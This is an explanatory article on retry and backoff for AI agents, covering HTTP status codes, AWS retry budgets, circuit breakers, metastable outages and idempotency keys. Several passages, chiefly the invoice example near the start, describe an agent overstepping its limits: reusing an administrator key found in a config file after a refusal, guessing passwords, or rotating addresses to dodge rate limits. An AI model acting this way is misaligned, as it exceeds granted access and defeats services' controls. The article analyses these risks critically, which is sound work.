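# Retry, backoff and the point where an AI agent's persistence becomes abuse

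## What a retry is, and what changes when an AI agent does it

A retry is the same request sent again, under the same identity, after a failure. Retries are very common in networked computing because connections drop and servers restart, and a request that fails now will often succeed a second later. Engineers have settled norms for retrying without doing damage: wait longer after each failure, cap the number of retries, and make repeated actions safe. AI agents now send many of these requests. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The same norms apply to agents, but agents can also do things the norms were not designed to cover.

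Suppose a company asks an agent to collect last month's invoices from a supplier's web service. The agent requests the list and gets an error. It can send the same request again, either immediately or after a wait. It can change the request, say by asking for one week instead of the whole month. It can use a different credential (a password, access token or key that proves who is asking), perhaps an administrator's key it found in a configuration file. Or it can stop and report that it could not get the invoices.

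Strictly speaking, a retry is the same request sent again, either immediately or after a delay. Developers of agent tools often also call it a retry when the model changes the parameters. This looser usage hides a difference in permission, since being allowed to repeat a request does not obviously include being allowed to make a different one, or to make it as somebody else.

The right next step depends mostly on why the request failed. A transient failure, such as a server restarting or a network link being briefly congested, clears with time, without anyone changing the request or the system's settings. A permanent failure, such as a mistyped address, a key the supplier has revoked or an invoice that does not exist, recurs on every attempt until someone changes something. The client (the program that sends the request) usually gets only a short message and has to infer the cause from it.

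### The responses a client has to interpret

Most of the services that matter here communicate over HTTP, the web's protocol, in which every response carries a three-digit status code. RFC 9110, the HTTP specification, assigns codes beginning with 4 to cases where the client seems to have made an error, and codes beginning with 5 to cases where the server has made an error or cannot do what the client asked. For both, the server should also send an explanation that says whether the condition is temporary or permanent. In standards, "should" is weaker than "must", so a client cannot count on getting an explanation.

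Readers need to know only five HTTP status codes to follow the argument about retrying. RFC 9110 defines 401, 403, 404 and 503, and *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines 429.

| Response | Meaning | What the client may do next |
|---|---|---|
| 401 Unauthorized | The request carried no valid credentials | Repeat it with new or replaced credentials. If the same demand comes back after a login attempt, show the server's explanation to the user |
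| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request and refuses it | Avoid repeating it automatically with the same credentials. Different ones are allowed, though the refusal may have nothing to do with credentials |
| 404 Not Found | The server found nothing at that address, or will not disclose that something is there | No instruction. The code does not indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent |
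| 429 Too Many Requests | The user has sent too many requests in a given time | Wait, for the time in the Retry-After header if the server sent one |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or under maintenance for the time being | Wait, again for the time in the Retry-After header if the server sent one |

The Retry-After header is a line in the server's response that specifies how long the client should wait before asking again. Its value is either a date and time or a number of seconds, so "Retry-After: 120" means two minutes. In Nottingham and Fielding's example for 429, a website allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and sends the value 3600, or one hour. The header is optional with both 429 and 503. Without it, the client has to choose its own wait, and engineers usually make that wait longer after each failed attempt, a practice called backoff.

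A rate limit is a cap on how many requests one account, key or address may send in a period. Nottingham and Fielding do not define how a server identifies the user or counts the requests. A server may count requests for a single resource or across a group of servers, and may recognise the user by login or by cookie. It does not have to send 429 to a client that exceeds the limit. Answering every excess request uses resources, so a server under attack may drop the connection instead, which looks like a network fault from the client's side. A server may also answer 404 instead of 403 to hide that a forbidden resource exists.

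Permission to retry with different credentials looks odder when the client is an agent. The RFC Editor's text describes the client "obtaining credentials from the user as appropriate", which fits a browser with a person using it. An agent with access to files may find a working key without asking anyone, and the status code is the same whether the user supplied the key or the agent found it.

### The agent loop and its two places of retrying

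An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model makes tool calls, each a structured request to an outside function or service. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs these calls, returns the results and may retry on its own. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then try again with the new information. Bolin noted that the model may make hundreds of tool calls on one instruction before the cycle ends.

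Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude, the company's model, to fix the failing tests in a file. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it, and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it answers in plain text. Failures are a normal part of this loop, which is useful because the model can respond to a bad result by trying something else. An error from another company's server reaches the model by the same path as a failed test on the user's own machine. By default, the loop continues until the model decides to stop, with no limit on round trips or cost, although Anthropic recommends that developers set a budget for agents in production.

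Retrying can happen at two levels. The lower one is in the harness or in a client library, packaged code that programs use to talk to a particular service. AWS's *Retry behavior* sets out the rules for the libraries of Amazon's cloud business, as revised in 2026, though developers still have to switch the revision on. After a failed request, the library classifies the error as transient, throttling (the service refused the request because of a rate limit) or non-retryable. It checks the specific error code first and falls back on the HTTP status. The library therefore repeats a request that failed with "RequestTimeout" but gives up at once on "ValidationException", even when both responses have status 400.

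The library treats a denial of access as non-retryable and returns it immediately to the calling program. For a retryable error, the library checks that it has attempts left (the usual default is three, including the original request) and that it hasn't used up its retry budget, which limits total retries and which successful requests refill. If it can retry, it waits and sends the same request again. The calling program receives either a success or one final error.

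Fixed rules like these can misclassify an error. AWS, for example, treats a failed lookup of a server's name as transient, but a misspelled name will fail every time. The mistake does little harm, because the library stops after two more attempts. The library won't search for another key, and anyone can read the rules beforehand to learn the worst it will do.

The upper level is the model, which reads the error and then generates its next action. The loop Bolin described has no step that classifies the failure or makes the model wait. A model can wait only by calling a tool that waits, such as a sleep command in a shell.

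Tool developers have deliberately routed errors to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Its *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Protocol errors concern the structure of the exchange, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and the client software may keep them from the model. Tool execution errors include failures of an outside service, invalid inputs and breaches of business rules, and the client software should pass these on so that the model can "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". MCP's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a design proposal since made final, explains that a model can correct a bad argument only if the error message enters its context, and that it can then finish more tasks without human help.

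*Errors*, in the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, gives an example of this working well. A model asks a note-reading tool for a note with the identifier "drafts". The tool replies that no such note exists and lists the only available identifier, "welcome". The model calls the tool again with "welcome" and succeeds. However, the same documentation puts missing records, bad arguments and transient faults in other services into this one channel, and reminds developers that the model has only the text of the message to work with. So the model has to work out from a sentence or two of English whether a failure is transient or permanent, which the AWS library does by looking it up in a table.

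Refusals also reach the model this way. Anthropic says that when a user's permission settings block a tool call, Claude receives a rejection message as the result and "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". This is a vendor's description of its own product, without figures, and it covers refusals by the harness rather than by an outside service. Still, Anthropic presents both reactions as normal. A different approach might be a harmless alternative, such as reading a file with another tool, or a way around what the user meant to forbid, and the description does not distinguish between them.

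Retries at the two levels can also multiply. If a library sends three requests before it returns an error, and the model then makes the same tool call twice more, the service receives nine requests while the model's history shows three tool calls.

### What a model can vary, and the harm it can do

Ordinary retry code can only repeat the same request, while a model can change the request, the credential, the route and the apparent sender. In the invoice example, it might shorten the date range, switch to the administrator's key, fetch the invoices from a cached copy or a different address on the supplier's site, or send requests from another network address so that they seem to come from a new visitor.

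Each of these has innocent uses. Services do reject date ranges for being too long, and a user may have supplied two keys because they work with two departments. Even posing as other software can be innocent. Clients identify themselves in the User-Agent header, and the HTTP specification only encourages developers not to use the names of other products. If a client does so, the server can assume that the user wants pages tailored to the product it imitates. That advice concerns compatibility between programs, so it offers little guidance on a client that changes its name because the server has just refused its request.

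People have long written programs that try one password after another or rotate through network addresses, but somebody had to decide on that behaviour and write the code for it. An agent may behave this way without anyone having chosen or coded the behaviour. The company asked for invoices, the developer gave the model a shell and access to some files, and the agent's loop produced the request with the administrator's key.

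Persistence does harm in three main ways, and the five HTTP responses roughly indicate where each one starts. Repeated requests put load on a service, and a 503 usually means the service is already overloaded. AWS warns that clients that keep retrying at full rate during a disruption can delay recovery. After a 401, each new password an agent tries is a guess at a secret, regardless of why the agent needs access. After a 429, an agent that continues from a second account or a new address is evading the limit, because the server counts its requests as someone else's.

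A well-meant retry can also do harm by carrying out an action twice. If an agent sends a payment and the connection times out, the client can't determine whether the request or the confirmation was lost. If the payment went through, even a properly spaced retry under the same identity can charge the customer again.

The number of attempts alone does not determine where legitimate retrying ends. After a 503, the AWS library by default sends the same request up to two more times, but an agent that tries two new passwords after a 401 is guessing at the login to somebody's account. A program that checks for a finished report every two minutes, as the server's Retry-After header specified, sends 30 requests an hour and probably bothers nobody. An agent that gets a 403 and then uses the administrator's key bypasses the refusal with only one more request.

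## How backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers protect a failing service

Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because they use more of a server's time to give one client a better chance of success. They work well when failures are rare. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, allowing two retries cuts a client's failure rate to 0.1% and sends the server only 11% more requests. But if the server is overloaded and every attempt fails, the same two retries triple the requests it receives. Engineers therefore limit both the timing and the number of retries.

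### The steps of a retry

AWS's client libraries show how the parts fit together. Developers at first had to switch on the 2026 version of the retry rules, but AWS made it the default from 10 November 2026 and removed the switch, though availability varies between libraries. After a failed request, the library goes through these steps:

1. It classifies the error, and returns a non-retryable one, such as a denial of access, at once.
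2. It checks the attempt limit, by default three.
3. It checks the retry budget. If the budget has run out, it returns the error.
4. It computes a delay from the type of error and the number of retries so far.
5. It waits for that long and sends the same request again. If that fails too, it goes back to the first step.

All of this assumes that repeating the request is safe, which is a separate problem for payments and other actions with side effects. The delay comes from this formula:

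delay = random(0, 1) × min(20,000 ms, base × 2^retry)

Here random(0, 1) is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and "retry" is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is 50 ms for transient errors and 1,000 ms for throttling. The doubling is called exponential backoff, and the random factor is called jitter.

After a 503, the library waits up to 50 ms before the first retry and up to 100 ms before the second, for an average total of about 75 ms. After a throttling error, the two waits average 1.5 seconds in total. AWS reasons that transient faults typically clear within milliseconds, while a service that is throttling its clients needs time to recover capacity. The 20-second cap takes effect only at the tenth retry for transient errors and the sixth for throttling, so a client with the default settings never reaches it. AWS explained in May 2026 that, before the revision,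 each library used one base delay for both kinds of error, ranging from 10 ms to 1,000 ms depending on the programming language.

A service can also specify how long the client should wait. Some AWS services send a delay in an AWS-specific header, and the library follows it but waits no less than its own computed backoff and no more than 5 seconds beyond that. The longest delay it will accept from a server is therefore 25 seconds. If a rate limit takes an hour to reset, the library's caller has to handle the wait, which in an agent means the harness or the model.

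Classifying errors as retryable or not is probably the easiest step to get wrong. AWS's design guidance *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* lists retrying errors clearly caused by missing permissions as a common mistake. But the Amazon Builders' Library points out that in systems where changes take time to spread between machines, a client error can become a success a moment later. A program might create a record, ask for it immediately, and get a 404 from a machine that hasn't received it yet. A retry library with fixed rules wouldn't retry, whereas a model can sensibly ask again if its context shows that it just created the record.

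### What backoff and jitter can do

Suppose a server fails briefly and 1,000 clients receive a 503 at the same moment. With exponential backoff and no jitter, all 1,000 send their first retry exactly 50 ms later. The server accepts what it can, and the rejected clients all retry 100 ms after that, so their requests still arrive together despite the longer wait. With AWS's random factor, the first retries arrive evenly over the 50 ms, averaging 20 per millisecond. Engineers call this full jitter because the wait can fall anywhere between zero and the maximum.

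Full jitter spreads retries over time but doesn't reduce their number. When 1,000 clients retry at 20 per millisecond, a server that can handle 5 per millisecond still turns away about 750 of them. Those 750 clients then wait up to 100 ms each, starting from different moments, so their second retries arrive over roughly 150 ms, at an average of 5 per millisecond. The rate falls because each round of retries is spread over a longer period than the one before.

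Agents that share a model provider's rate limit can bunch up in the same way. The practitioner's blog post *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes 100 workers that hit a limit together, wait one second and return within 200 ms of one another. If the provider can accept only 60, the other 40 fail together and are more closely synchronised than before.

The standard evidence for jitter is a simulation that Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, published in 2015. Many clients tried to update the same data, and a client had to start over if another client changed the data between its read and its write. By tianpan.co's account, exponential backoff alone barely reduced the contention, because the retries still arrived in clusters, only further apart. Backoff without jitter did by far the worst, and full jitter did best overall. In *Jitter*, Brooker concluded that backoff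 is good but doesn't on its own prevent wasted time and effort. The simulation tested clients colliding with one another, a somewhat different problem from an overloaded server, though Brooker thought the lesson held for all distributed systems.

Brooker's *What is Backoff For?* (2022) argues that backoff helps with a short spike of overload, roughly one that lasts no longer than clients are willing to wait, because it moves requests to a quieter moment. In a longer overload, backoff helps only if waiting reduces the total work that clients send.

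Whether backoff reduces the load on a service depends on how the clients behave. Brooker's first example is a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. If a customer's browser waits before retrying, the customer still wants the page and other customers keep arriving regardless, so backoff only delays the work. His second example is a fleet of workers that take jobs from a queue one at a time. A worker that is waiting to retry cannot start its next job, so the service receives fewer requests. In Brooker's simulations, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries when a very large number of clients faced a long overload, but it was very effective with a limited number of clients working one request at a time.

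Brooker uses "number of clients" to mean the number of things working in parallel, so a single program that starts a new thread for every request can behave like an unlimited number of clients. An agent that waits for each tool result before continuing is like one of the queue workers, and making it wait before retrying reduces the load it creates. If it starts ten subagents (further agents that work on parts of the task in parallel), the service faces ten such workers, which is still manageable. But a million people who each give an agent one task are much more like the website's customers, and backoff inside each agent does little about a long overload.

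### The retry budget

A retry budget limits the total number of retries, which backoff cannot do. AWS's library calls this budget a retry quota and starts it at 500 tokens. Each retry uses 14 tokens after a transient error and 5 after a throttling error. If the retry succeeds, the library returns those tokens. A request that succeeds at the first attempt adds 1 token, up to the maximum of 500. When the budget runs out, the library stops retrying but still sends every new request once.

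In a total outage no request succeeds, so nothing refills the retry budget. Each retry after a transient error uses 14 of the budget's 500 tokens, so the client can send 35 such retries before it is limited to one attempt per request. When each retry used 5 tokens, the client could send 100. AWS raised the number because dropped connections and internal server errors are often signs of a service-wide problem, in which further retries are unlikely to succeed.

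AWS puts the point at which the budget starts to drain at about 22% of requests for transient errors and about 32% for throttling. Both figures follow from the token prices by simple arithmetic, if each attempt fails independently with the same probability p. A request that succeeds first time adds 1 token, and this happens with probability 1 − p. A request that succeeds on the first retry costs nothing, because of the refund. A request that succeeds on the second retry costs 14 tokens, and one that fails all three times costs 28. The expected loss per request is 14p²(1 − p) + 28p³, which simplifies to 14p²(1 + p). Gains and losses therefore balance when

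1 − p = 14p²(1 + p)

The solution is about 21.5%. With a price of 5 tokens instead of 14, it is about 32.1%.

If the same requests fail on every attempt, as requests to a misspelled server name do, the budget starts to drain when only 3.4% of requests fail. Each of those requests costs 28 tokens and earns no refund, so the break-even point is where 1 − p = 28p. If 5% of requests fail this way, a full budget lasts about 1,100 requests. AWS describes its 22% as the share of requests with "sustained" failures, which sounds more like this second case, but the number fits only the first.

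| | Transient error | Throttling error |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first retry | 0–50 ms | 0–1,000 ms |
| Wait before the second retry | 0–100 ms | 0–2,000 ms |
| Price of a retry | 14 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Retries in a total outage (arithmetic) | 35 | 100 |
| Draining starts, independent failures (arithmetic) | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| Draining starts, same requests always fail (arithmetic) | 3.4% | 9.1% |

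*Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes two limits on retries. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a datacentre is rejecting most of its traffic, the three-attempt limit alone lets the number of requests grow to almost three times the original. Adding the 10% rule limits the total to 1.1 times the original. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, another chapter, suggests a simpler budget of 60 retries a minute for each process.

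When the retry budget is empty, the library returns errors immediately, so a program that calls it in a tight loop sends new requests faster than before. Because of this, AWS added a wait before the error for four polling operations that programs usually call in such loops. An agent's loop is similar. For operations other than those four, the only pause between a failed call and the next is the time the model takes to write the next call, unless the harness adds a delay.

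### Circuit breakers, and why some engineers prefer budgets

A circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, stops all calls to a service after repeated failures. It has three states. While it is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts recent failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens, and every call returns an error immediately without reaching the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few calls through as a test. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

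A circuit breaker also protects the client. In an example from *Napkin Problem 11*, an article on tuning circuit breakers, a call to a database times out after five seconds. Without a breaker, every call to a failed database would occupy part of the calling program for those five seconds, and a busy program could soon have no capacity left for other work. Semian, the breaker library the article discusses, can use a shorter timeout in the half-open state, on the assumption that a program can tolerate slow calls in normal times but not during a failure.

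Large services are designed to fail in parts, and Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, objects that a circuit breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one. In Brooker's example, a database stores its records on three groups of machines by initial letter (A to H, I to R, and S to Z), and the first group becomes overloaded when many people called Aaron sign up at once. Opening the breaker also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose records are on working machines, while leaving it closed does nothing for the overloaded group. To avoid this, the breaker would have to predict whether a particular call will succeed, but clients usually don't know enough about the inside of a service to do that.

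According to the Amazon Builders' Library, circuit breakers make a system hard to test because they give it two distinct modes of behaviour, and they can also add significant time to recovery. The IEEE Computer Society says recovery is slower because the breaker blocks every request, even though the service may still be able to process some. Amazon has preferred token buckets, the mechanism behind its retry budget, and built them into its libraries in 2016.

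As a compromise, the breaker can block retries but let first attempts through. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random, and compared this version with a token bucket, three unconditional retries and no retries. Three unconditional retries gave the best success rate but added a lot of load. The token bucket did about as well at low failure rates and added limited load at high ones. The breaker added no load at high failure rates, but it opened at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated the failure rate from its own small sample.

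He then divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With many small clients, the breakers opened so early that the system behaved almost as if it had no retries, while the token buckets, each of which started full, emptied too slowly to limit retries much. The model did not include overload, so we can't tell from it whether either method would end an outage. The result about small clients seems important for agents, which often run as many short-lived programs. AWS's budget usually belongs to one client object and never extends beyond one process. An agent that runs AWS's command-line tool from a shell starts a new process for each command, so it presumably gets a fresh 500 tokens every time.

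Agents also weaken the case for retry budgets, because when a model repeats a failed tool call, the library counts it as a new first attempt, which a budget never blocks. A full circuit breaker does block first attempts, so its bluntness, which is Brooker's main complaint about it, may be an advantage when the retrying happens above the library.

Clients can also limit first attempts more mildly than a circuit breaker does. AWS's libraries have an optional mode that slows all of a client's requests when a service throttles some of them. AWS recommends it for programs that call a single resource at high volume, including some AI workloads, but advises against it as a general default because throttling on one resource slows calls to every other. Circuit breakers have the same weakness in a more severe form. Google's clients count the requests they attempted and the requests the service accepted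 over the last two minutes. Once attempts exceed twice the number accepted, the client starts to drop some requests itself, and it drops a larger share as the gap grows. Google reports that this works well in practice. However, many agents send requests only now and then, and Google says the method may not suit such clients because they have too little information about the state of the service.

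### Retry amplification

Retry limits in one layer of software are much less effective when other layers also retry. Suppose a web page calls an application server, which uses a library to call a database, and each of the three makes up to three attempts. If the database keeps failing, the library sends it three requests before reporting one failure to the application server. The application server tries three times, which makes nine requests, and the web page tries three times, so one click produces 27. Google's example has three layers with four attempts each, which produces 64 requests. Amazon's has five layers with three attempts each, which multiplies the load on the database by 243.

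In an agent, the model is one of the layers that can retry. Suppose the library makes three attempts each time it is called, the tool wrapper (the harness code that runs the tool) calls the library three times, and the model issues the tool call four times before giving up. The service then receives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 requests. If all ten of an agent's subagents hit the same failure, the service receives 360. These numbers are assumptions, and how often models actually repeat a failed call would need to be measured.

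Layering also undoes exponential backoff. Each time the wrapper calls the library again, the library's retry count restarts from zero, so its wait never exceeds 100 ms. With AWS's delays for transient errors, the 36 requests include less than a second of waiting on average. If the library alone had made all 36 attempts, the waits would have kept doubling up to the 20-second cap and totaled about four and a half minutes on average. The time the model spends writing slows the sequence somewhat, but the wrapper's three calls can follow one another immediately.

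AWS's retry budget would not stop this agent either. The library counts the 36 requests as 12 first attempts and 24 retries. At 14 tokens each, the retries use 336 of the 500 tokens available. If all ten subagents shared one client object, the budget would allow 35 retries between them, and the total would fall from 360 requests to 155. Of those, 120 would be first attempts, which the budget never blocks.

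The usual advice is to retry in only one layer. At Google this is the layer directly above the one that rejects the request. If that layer gives up, it returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", which the layers above it are supposed to obey. Google's clients also attach to each request a count of how many times they have already sent it. If a server receives many requests with high counts, its neighbours are probably overloaded too, so it tells clients not to retry. If the model issues a call again, the count would presumably restart at zero, and the server would treat the retry as a new request.

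tianpan.co (2026) applies the single-layer rule to agents: at most two or three retries of any operation across the whole stack, so that if the library retries, the gateway and the agent loop do not. That is sound advice, but it's harder to follow than it looks. A developer can set the number of retries in a wrapper to zero. There is no equivalent setting for a model that reads an error message and decides to call the tool again, so the developer has to rely on instructions or have the harness refuse the call.

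Retries can also harm the agent's own user. In a case that tianpan.co describes, an agent reaches its rate limit and retries, and the retries hit the same limit. The agent spends the rest of the session competing with itself for the user's allowance and finishes none of the work, even though every request may have been legitimate.

### Outages that continue after their cause has gone

Retries can keep a service down after the original problem is over. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the client sends those again a second later, on top of the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200 requests, and 300 the second after that. At that pace, about 6,000 requests a second are failing after one minute, although new requests exceed capacity by only 1%.

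Now suppose that demand drops to 9,000 requests a second, which is below capacity, while 6,000 retries are also arriving. Google notes that the problem may persist, depending partly on how much work it takes to return an error. To illustrate with invented figures, if rejecting a request takes no work, the server handles 10,000 of the 15,000 requests, then 10,000 of the next 14,000, and clears the backlog in about six seconds. If rejecting a request takes half as much work as serving it, the server can serve only 5,000 in the first second, because rejecting the other 10,000 uses half its capacity. In the next second it receives 19,000 requests and serves 1,000. In the third it receives 27,000 and serves none, because the rejections alone exceed its capacity, even though it could normally handle this level of demand. Google's 10% retry rule would have held traffic to about 9,900 requests a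 second, which is within capacity.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern metastable failure. A trigger, such as a spike in load or a loss of capacity, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. The paper treats the loop as the root cause and the trigger as secondary, a point Brooker (2021) highlighted in his commentary. He recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and others have long known about such problems.

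Slow answers can cause the loop even if the service rejects no requests. In an example from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a service that can handle 300 requests a second has a normal load of 280. Something slows it down until its answers arrive after the clients' timeouts, so the clients send every request again. The load doubles to 560 requests a second and stays there after the original problem is gone. Much of the server's work is then wasted. If a client gives up after 10 seconds but its request waits in a queue for 11, the server may still process it and send an answer that nobody is waiting for.

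Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from many organisations to find out how common metastable failures are (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, they studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations, and retries helped to sustain more than half of them. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. A blog summary, *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023), adds that load spikes triggered about 35% of the cases, while faulty deployments and hidden bugs made up 45% of the triggers.

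The sample has only twenty-two cases, all of them incidents that someone chose to describe in public, so "more than half" is weak evidence about outages in general. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) also consider them rare, but stress that the affected systems do not recover on their own.

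Recovery requires breaking the loop, usually by cutting the load far below its normal level. Google gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Going back to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because most of the servers are down by then and each one that restarts gets more requests than it can handle. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover.

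The operators can also fix the clients' retry behaviour, but this usually means releasing new code, which may be too slow to help. For mobile apps it can take weeks, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, because users have to install the update. With agents, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, because some of the retrying comes from the model's response to an error message. The developer can change the agent's instructions or cap its tool calls, but the operator of the failing service can do neither and has to turn the requests away.

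## When repeating an action does it twice

Suppose an agent charges a customer $40 through a payment service and the connection times out. The request may have failed before the service acted on it, the charge may still be processing, or the charge may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases. If it sends the charge again, the customer pays once in the first case and twice in the other two.

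Backoff helps an overloaded service recover, but it doesn't stop a repeated action from taking effect twice. A second charge costs the customer $40 whether it arrives after 50 milliseconds or an hour. The same goes for publishing a software release or sending an email. A repeat is safe if the service can recognise it as a repeat, or if the agent can establish that the first request did nothing and never will.

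### Idempotent operations and idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to it is not. HTTP defines GET, PUT and DELETE requests as idempotent, but not POST requests, which services typically use to create things such as charges.

An idempotency key makes a POST request safe to repeat. It is an identifier that the client sends with the request so that the service can recognise a second copy. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* set out how this works at one large payment company. Under version 1 of its interface, the steps are:

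1. The client creates a key before the first attempt, usually a long random string, and sends it in a header with the charge.
2. Once Stripe has begun to execute the charge, it saves the status code and body of its response under that key.
3. If the response gets lost, the client sends the same charge with the same key. Stripe returns the saved response and does not charge the customer again.
4. If the first request is still running, Stripe answers with status 409 (a conflict). The client should wait and then send the same key and parameters again.
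5. If the key arrives with different parameters, Stripe returns an error.
6. Stripe keeps the key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. After that, the same key starts a new charge.

Because idempotency keys expire, an agent can use the right key and still charge a customer twice, for instance if it resumes an unfinished task two days later. Stripe tells clients to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request, whether with the old key or a new one, and to look up the charge or ask its support staff what happened. Some services keep keys for much less time; Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes.

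A status of 500 reports an internal server error, but Stripe warns that the charge may have taken effect anyway. Stripe also saves the 500 as the response for that key, so retrying with the same key is harmless but returns the same error each time. Retrying with a new key would get a fresh answer but might charge the customer twice. In version 2 of the interface, if the client retries within 30 days, Stripe tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response.

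Idempotency keys can also fail to prevent duplicates when a model retries. Stripe's client libraries can create keys automatically, but Stripe says that a program that retries across separate library calls must create the key itself, save it and supply it each time. When a model repeats a failed tool call, the harness normally makes a separate library call. Unless the harness or the model reuses the old key, the library will presumably create a new one, and Stripe will treat the repeat as a new charge.

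A model may also reword the request when it retries. If it changes the charge's description even slightly, the parameters no longer match and Stripe returns an error, which prevents a second charge. But the model might then make up another key, which could let the second charge through. Stripe requires a client to establish that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running before changing the parameters. The Model Context Protocol's advice to "retry with adjusted parameters" suits a request that the service rejected as invalid, but it is dangerous after a timeout.

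There is still no finished web standard for this. In July 2021 the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, announced the first working-group draft of an Idempotency-Key header on a mailing list (*I-D Action*, 2021). Jena and Dalal's (2025) version expired in April 2026. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) published a new draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, on 22 October 2026. Under this draft, a service would return error 400 if a required key is missing, 422 if a client reuses a key with different content, and 409 if the first request is still running. The correct response to a retry sent after the first request has finished is still open for discussion.

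Several payment companies already use the proposed header name, Idempotency-Key, but PayPal calls its header PayPal-Request-Id and Square puts the key in the request body. The draft therefore cautions that a client can't assume that an unfamiliar service will honour a key. An agent that sends the header to such a service may get no protection against duplicate actions.

### When a retry is justified

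Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turned these conditions into a rule:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here *a* is the proposed retry, including its key, if any. The observation *o* is what the client has seen, such as a timeout followed by an empty search result. The contract *c* is what the service guarantees about keys and lookups. W(o, c) is the set of states of the world consistent with *o* and *c*.

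A retry is justified under either of two conditions. The first is that it carries a valid key, which binds the service not to act twice. The second is that the first attempt has ended and had no effect in every state of the world consistent with the evidence. It isn't enough that the effect is absent now, because a request that is still running could produce it later. If the observation contradicts the contract, no state is possible and the second condition holds trivially. Liu and colleagues therefore require the client to reject the contradiction rather than treat it as permission to retry.

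In one of their tasks, an agent tries to create release v1.2.3 of a program, using the key "key-A", and the call times out. The agent looks for the release and gets "not found". The contract says that lookups can be out of date and that a pending request may still take effect. The number of releases at the end depends on which of three states the world was in:

| What happened to the first request | Retry with the original key | Retry with a different key | No retry |
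|---|---|---|---|
| It ended without any effect | 1 release | 1 release | 0 releases |
| It is still running and will finish | 1 release | 2 releases | 1 release |
| It finished, but the lookup is out of date | 1 release | 2 releases | 1 release |

If the agent retries with a different key, "key-B", the result depends on what happened to the first request. If the first request failed, the retry creates the only release. If it is still running or has already finished, both requests create a release, because the service treats key-B as unrelated to key-A. The rule counts the retry as unjustified in all three states, even the one where it worked, because the agent had no evidence that the first request had failed. A test that checks only the final result would miss the error in that state.

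### What an agent can learn by checking first

If the service offers no keys, the agent has to find out whether its action took effect before repeating it. *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) tests whether models do this, using pairs of software-engineering tasks. Both tasks in a pair time out identically, but the action has secretly taken effect in only one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the first request's status or had a stable key.

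One remedy is to put the check into the harness. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, wrote a wrapper that checks, after an ambiguous error, whether the intended result already exists. It repeats the call, with an idempotency key, only if the result is missing. They compared it with plain retrying in 300 runs of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks. When faults were most frequent, plain retrying produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs of the task that included sending a new customer one welcome message, and the wrapper did so in 20%. In the other task, recording an invoice, the figures were 76% and 20%.

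The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because Mansoor and colleagues told the baseline model to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each method also had only 25 runs per task at each fault level. In a separate run, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, with 20% duplicates to the wrapper's 28% and 80% task success to its 72%. So most of the benefit seems to come from checking, and each further attempt adds another chance for something to go wrong.

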